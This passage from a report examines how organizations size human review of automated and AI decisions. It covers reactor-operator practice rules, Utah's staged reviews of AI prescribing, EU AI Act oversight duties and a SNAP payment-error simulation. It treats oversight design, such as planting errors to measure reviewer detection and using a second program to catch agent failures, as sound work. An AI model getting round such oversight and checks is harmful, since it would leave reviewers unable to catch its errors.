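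The budget must also cover the other costs of checking, such as the travel money that the FAA's United office lacked. The insurer could set money aside for extra reviews that start automatically when the detection rate falls below a limit, much as the second weekly inspection resumes under the American track waiver.

Organizations should record the hours people actually spend checking, because managers can give a reviewer other work without cutting the position. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that AI companies track how researchers divide their time, and list this among the most feasible ways to monitor oversight. They also recommend reviewing past errors to learn how well oversight worked, though they expect this to take the most effort. Their proposals concern AI research, but an insurer could keep the same records.

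#### Counting the losses before the jobs go

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues want organizations to consider these losses before automating a job. Their procedure requires a net benefit of at least 15%, then scores the job from 0 to 1 on the loss of unwritten knowledge, the loss of resilience, exposure to future regulation and the loss of public trust. If any score reaches 0.70, or their weighted average reaches 0.60, a person stays involved. Depending on the score, that person may keep doing the job, make decisions with the AI's help, or supervise the AI.

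The knowledge score, for instance, is based 40% on how hard the knowledge is to write down, 30% on how hard it would be to recover, and 30% on how much damage errors could do. These scores are not prices, and a manager cannot work out from them how many checkers to keep.

In one worked example, the procedure seems to underrate lost resilience. A loan-approval job with no manual fallback, poor detection of new threats and three other systems depending on it scores only 0.61 for lost resilience, which is low enough to pass. A British version of the job keeps a human supervisor because it scores 0.85 for regulatory exposure. Regulators may insist on a supervisor, but the lack of any fallback seems a better reason to keep one.

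The procedure also triggers a warning when an organization has automated at least 80% of the time in a process, but a single legally required human check cancels the warning, even if the person doing the check catches nothing. Staff at Santander's AI lab chose the weights and limits by agreement among themselves and tried the procedure on simplified job profiles, so nobody knows whether a high score predicts real losses. The procedure is useful mainly because managers must write down whether a manual fallback exists before they approve a staffing cut. Also testing the current staff would give the organization a baseline.

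### Rules that fix a number

Some of the following rules set a minimum amount of practice, a number of cases to review, or the number of people who must confirm a decision, but none specifies how many checkers an organization should employ.

| Rule | Number it sets |
|---|---|
| US power-reactor operators | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter |
| Utah, AI acne prescriptions (Nolla) | Doctor approves all for the first 100 patients, reviews all afterwards up to the 500th, then a weekly sample |
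| Utah, AI renewals of psychiatric medicines (Legion) | Doctor reviews 250 in advance and the next 1,000 afterwards, then a monthly sample |
| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification | Two people to confirm each identification |
| EU AI Act, other high-risk systems | None |

#### Reactor operators

A licensed operator at an American nuclear power plant must work at least 56 to 60 hours per quarter in the role, about 11% of a full-time job. According to eCFR's *Conditions of licenses*, an operator who works fewer hours must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before working alone again.

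People learn little about emergencies from quiet shifts, so the rules also require an annual operating test and yearly practice of specified abnormal events, as Gan and Gan note. They suggest that organizations using AI could copy this combination, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test and a supervised return for anyone who lapses. They would base the minimum on the detection target rather than on a number of hours.

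Aviation shows how setting a number can make a rule easier to verify. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often but did not set an amount. Three years later, federal auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so. An older type of rule, which requires three take-offs and landings within 90 days, is much easier to verify, though it covers only a small part of a pilot's skill.

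#### Utah's staged reviews

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which AI from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review in which doctors check less as the number of patients grows.

The arithmetic for the insurer's fault also applies here. A problem that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 39% chance of occurring among the first 500. If doctors found no seriously wrong prescription in those 500 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 170. That evidence may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would be weak for a more dangerous medicine. After the 500th patient, the size of the weekly sample determines how quickly doctors would notice a new fault.

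The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla lasts 12 months. It bars the company from using its terms of service to limit its liability for harm from the AI's outputs. This gives Nolla a financial reason to keep checking those outputs after the early stages, at least for harm that patients can prove.

Utah's pilot with Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines, has a pass mark as well as a set number of reviews. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the AI to reach more than 98% agreement with doctors in the first 250 cases and more than 99% in the next 1,000. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97% would still have about a 13% chance of passing the first stage. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because automation bias could raise the agreement rate if doctors see the AI's recommendation before making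 up their minds.

An older pilot shows that early reviews can produce enough disagreement to matter. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors agreed with 91% of the prescription renewals Doctronic's AI recommended in the first five months. The sample was small, and the company's own doctors did the reviews. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reports that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner must authorize every request.

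#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

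The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate. For systems without a waiver, the number of identifications determines the number of posts. If each person's check took six minutes, 10,000 identifications a year would take 2,000 hours, as many as the insurer's whole review programme.

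An amendment that took effect in July 2026 gave organizations more time to prepare. It moved the start date for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* lists a start date of 2 August 2028.

The effect will depend on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. An insurer with one well-trained reviewer for a million decisions might pass a checklist. Planting errors among those decisions would show what share the reviewer catches, and would cost far less than a full experiment.

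### Alternatives to more checkers

#### More false alarms

Reviewers can immediately catch more errors by flagging more doubtful cases. In the example with the middle-quality checker, staff working without the software would catch 78.9% of errors instead of 50.0% if they accepted a false-alarm rate of 20% rather than 5%. With the best checker, which leaves staff with the least skill, the same change would raise detection at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6%.

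Somebody would still have to resolve the false alarms, which would rise from about 1,000 to 4,000 a year in the insurer's 20,000 reviews. If each took half an hour, the extra 3,000 or so would take about 1,500 hours, more than one full-time post. Spending those hours on additional reviews would find the one-in-1,000 fault about a week sooner than flagging more cases would. Flagging more cases is therefore most useful in an emergency, when the insurer can change the reviewers' instructions in a day but cannot hire anyone that fast.

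#### Delay, suspension and limits on volume

An insurer can delay a decision on a large claim for a damaged roof until the software recovers or an expert arrives if the roof is already under a tarpaulin, but not when a customer needs money for a hotel that night.

Suspending the software is harder if the decisions must continue. The insurer's system makes about 19,000 decisions a week. At six minutes each, doing this by hand would take about 1,900 hours a week, the work of 77 full-time reviewers. A team of 1.5 can discover that the system has failed but cannot take over its work, so the insurer needs a separate plan for which claims to decide by hand.

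Organizations can also limit the number of cases. Naito shows that if the work grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years, while a limit on submissions curbs the growth itself. His argument applies to systems that anyone can flood with AI-written material, such as patent offices and scientific journals. An insurer with a stable number of customers needs a limit less, and limiting claims would hurt people with genuine losses.

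#### A second system

An independent program could check far more than 2% of decisions. It is less useful the more often it makes the same mistakes as the first program, and two AI models often make the same mistakes. Gan and Gan add that the same incorrect reference material may mislead both a person and a second model.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The researchers judged that an independent program reading this unused evidence could have caught most of the errors.

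That is encouraging, but the study did not run such a program, and it used an AI model to analyse the records. It also looked only at failures, so it gives no false-alarm rate. In 31% of the runs, something flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. A second system therefore needs a reliable way to stop or correct the first one. If a person is supposed to do that, the organization has to account for the alarms when it calculates staffing.

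### Food-benefit payments

A November 2026 simulation compares the cost of different ways to combine AI with human review in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income Americans buy food. State employees sometimes pay a household too much or too little. An experienced colleague can check a case before the payment goes out, but states do not have enough staff to check every case.

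SNAP has the independent standard that most of the earlier cases lacked. Every month, state auditors reinvestigate a random sample of households by interviewing them again and collecting new information. Chohlas-Wood used the auditors' records to simulate three methods of review. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by risk and reviewers search the riskiest ones for errors. In the second, AI reads the documents and flags specific discrepancies for reviewers to check. The third combines the two, with reviewers checking the AI's flags in order of risk and then searching the cases without flags.

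The aim was to bring payment errors below 6% of benefits in the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above that level.

| Method | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
|---|---|
| Risk scores alone | 25 of 27 |
| AI flags alone | 19 of 27 |
| Both combined | 26 of 27 |

In the 25 jurisdictions where both methods reached the target, review by risk score alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combined method. AI flags alone failed in some states because AI cannot detect what is missing from the documents, such as wages from a job the applicant never mentioned. In Massachusetts, reviewers ran out of errors that AI could flag before the state reached 6%.

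The size of the saving depends heavily on the assumptions, and no AI read any real case files. Chohlas-Wood assumed that AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the documents and that 80% of its flags would be right. Checking a flag would take five minutes and correct a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a case would take ten minutes and succeed half the time. A reviewer checking flags would correct almost eight errors an hour. The same reviewer could fix at most three parts of a case an hour by searching, even if every part contained an error.

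Changing these assumptions one at a time did not reverse the main result that the combined method was cheaper in most jurisdictions where both methods worked. But the number of jurisdictions where AI flags alone reached the target ranged from 14 to all 27, depending on which kinds of error AI could detect.

The combined method also misses some errors that reviewers would otherwise find incidentally, because when AI flags a case, they check only the flags. This is one reason the District of Columbia missed the target. The simulation also keeps the reviewers' success rate constant, although people who spend all day confirming mostly correct flags might become less careful. A state could test this by planting errors next to the flagged ones and counting how many of the planted errors reviewers notice.

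States have a strong reason to pay for these reviews. Starting in October 2027, a 2025 law requires any state with an error rate of 6% or more to pay at least 5% of its benefit costs. The federal government used to cover these costs in full. A state that issues $1 billion in benefits a year would owe at least $50 million annually. Chohlas-Wood estimates that an hour of review costs the state $30 after federal reimbursement, so $50 million would pay for about 1.7 million hours.

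The penalty does not reward all improvements equally, since a state at 5.9% avoids no further charge by hiring another reviewer. States can also avoid the penalty without improving their checks. Some have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme, which would reduce their bill but deprive households of payments meant to feed them.
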